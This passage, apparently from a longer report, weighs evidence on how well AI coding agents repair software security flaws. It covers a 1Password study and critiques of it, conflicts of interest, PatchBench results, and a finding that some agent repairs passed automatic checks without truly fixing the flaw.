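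The objection about wrong instructions explains only part of the result. When 1Password gave the models only verified guidance, the success rate rose from 26% to 31%, while incorrect guidance reduced it to 15%. The other objections are harder to dismiss, because the 31% doesn't show what the models could do with more reasoning and unrestricted testing. 1Password has since accepted that its constraints may have limited the agents.

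Another weakness of the study is that its percentages come mainly from AI graders. It also covers only six flaws, so even thousands of attempts are weak evidence of how other flaws would turn out. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile critique, points out that the study has no proper human comparison. It notes that in the two projects where the paper allows a check, the first human repair was also defective. Two cases are too few to establish a human failure rate, but they are a reason not to assume it is close to zero.

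Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, disputes the FLAWED paper's claim that there was very little earlier work on the subject, noting that it didn't cite Meta's AutoPatchBench. She also found arithmetic errors in the paper and points out that its "peer review" consisted of comments from three people in the industry.

Several of those involved have a stake in the answer. Trail of Bits and OpenAI run Patch the Planet, a programme that sends patches to open-source projects, and the 1Password paper criticised two of them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that projects had accepted 37 of the programme's patches in or soon after the first week, which is encouraging but doesn't show that all 37 were complete. Hussain used to work at Trail of Bits, and she says the 1Password paper's three authors did too.

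Tests on a wider range of flaws give higher success rates than 1Password's, though far below 86%. Wheeler cites PatchBench, which checked whether a repair removed the underlying flaw and kept the program working. The best agent solved 59% of PatchBench's 213 tasks, close to the 61% in the Northwestern study, and 67 tasks were not solved by any agent.

Passing the usual automatic checks is also weak evidence. In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, Team Atlanta had people judge whether each repair was correct, which took so much work that the team ran each configuration only once. The paper cites an earlier test in which an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly repaired 33 of 63 flaws. The published rates suggest that about 20 more of the agent's repairs passed every automatic check without correctly fixing the flaw.

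Wheeler advises against assuming that AI can correctly fix every flaw, but says it can be especially good at small, local repairs. In the photo-album case, a repair that rejects only the agent's image would stop the demonstration but might leave the memory error in place. The maintainer should test the repair with other malformed images, confirm that ordinary large photos still work, and have someone who knows the resizing code read the change.
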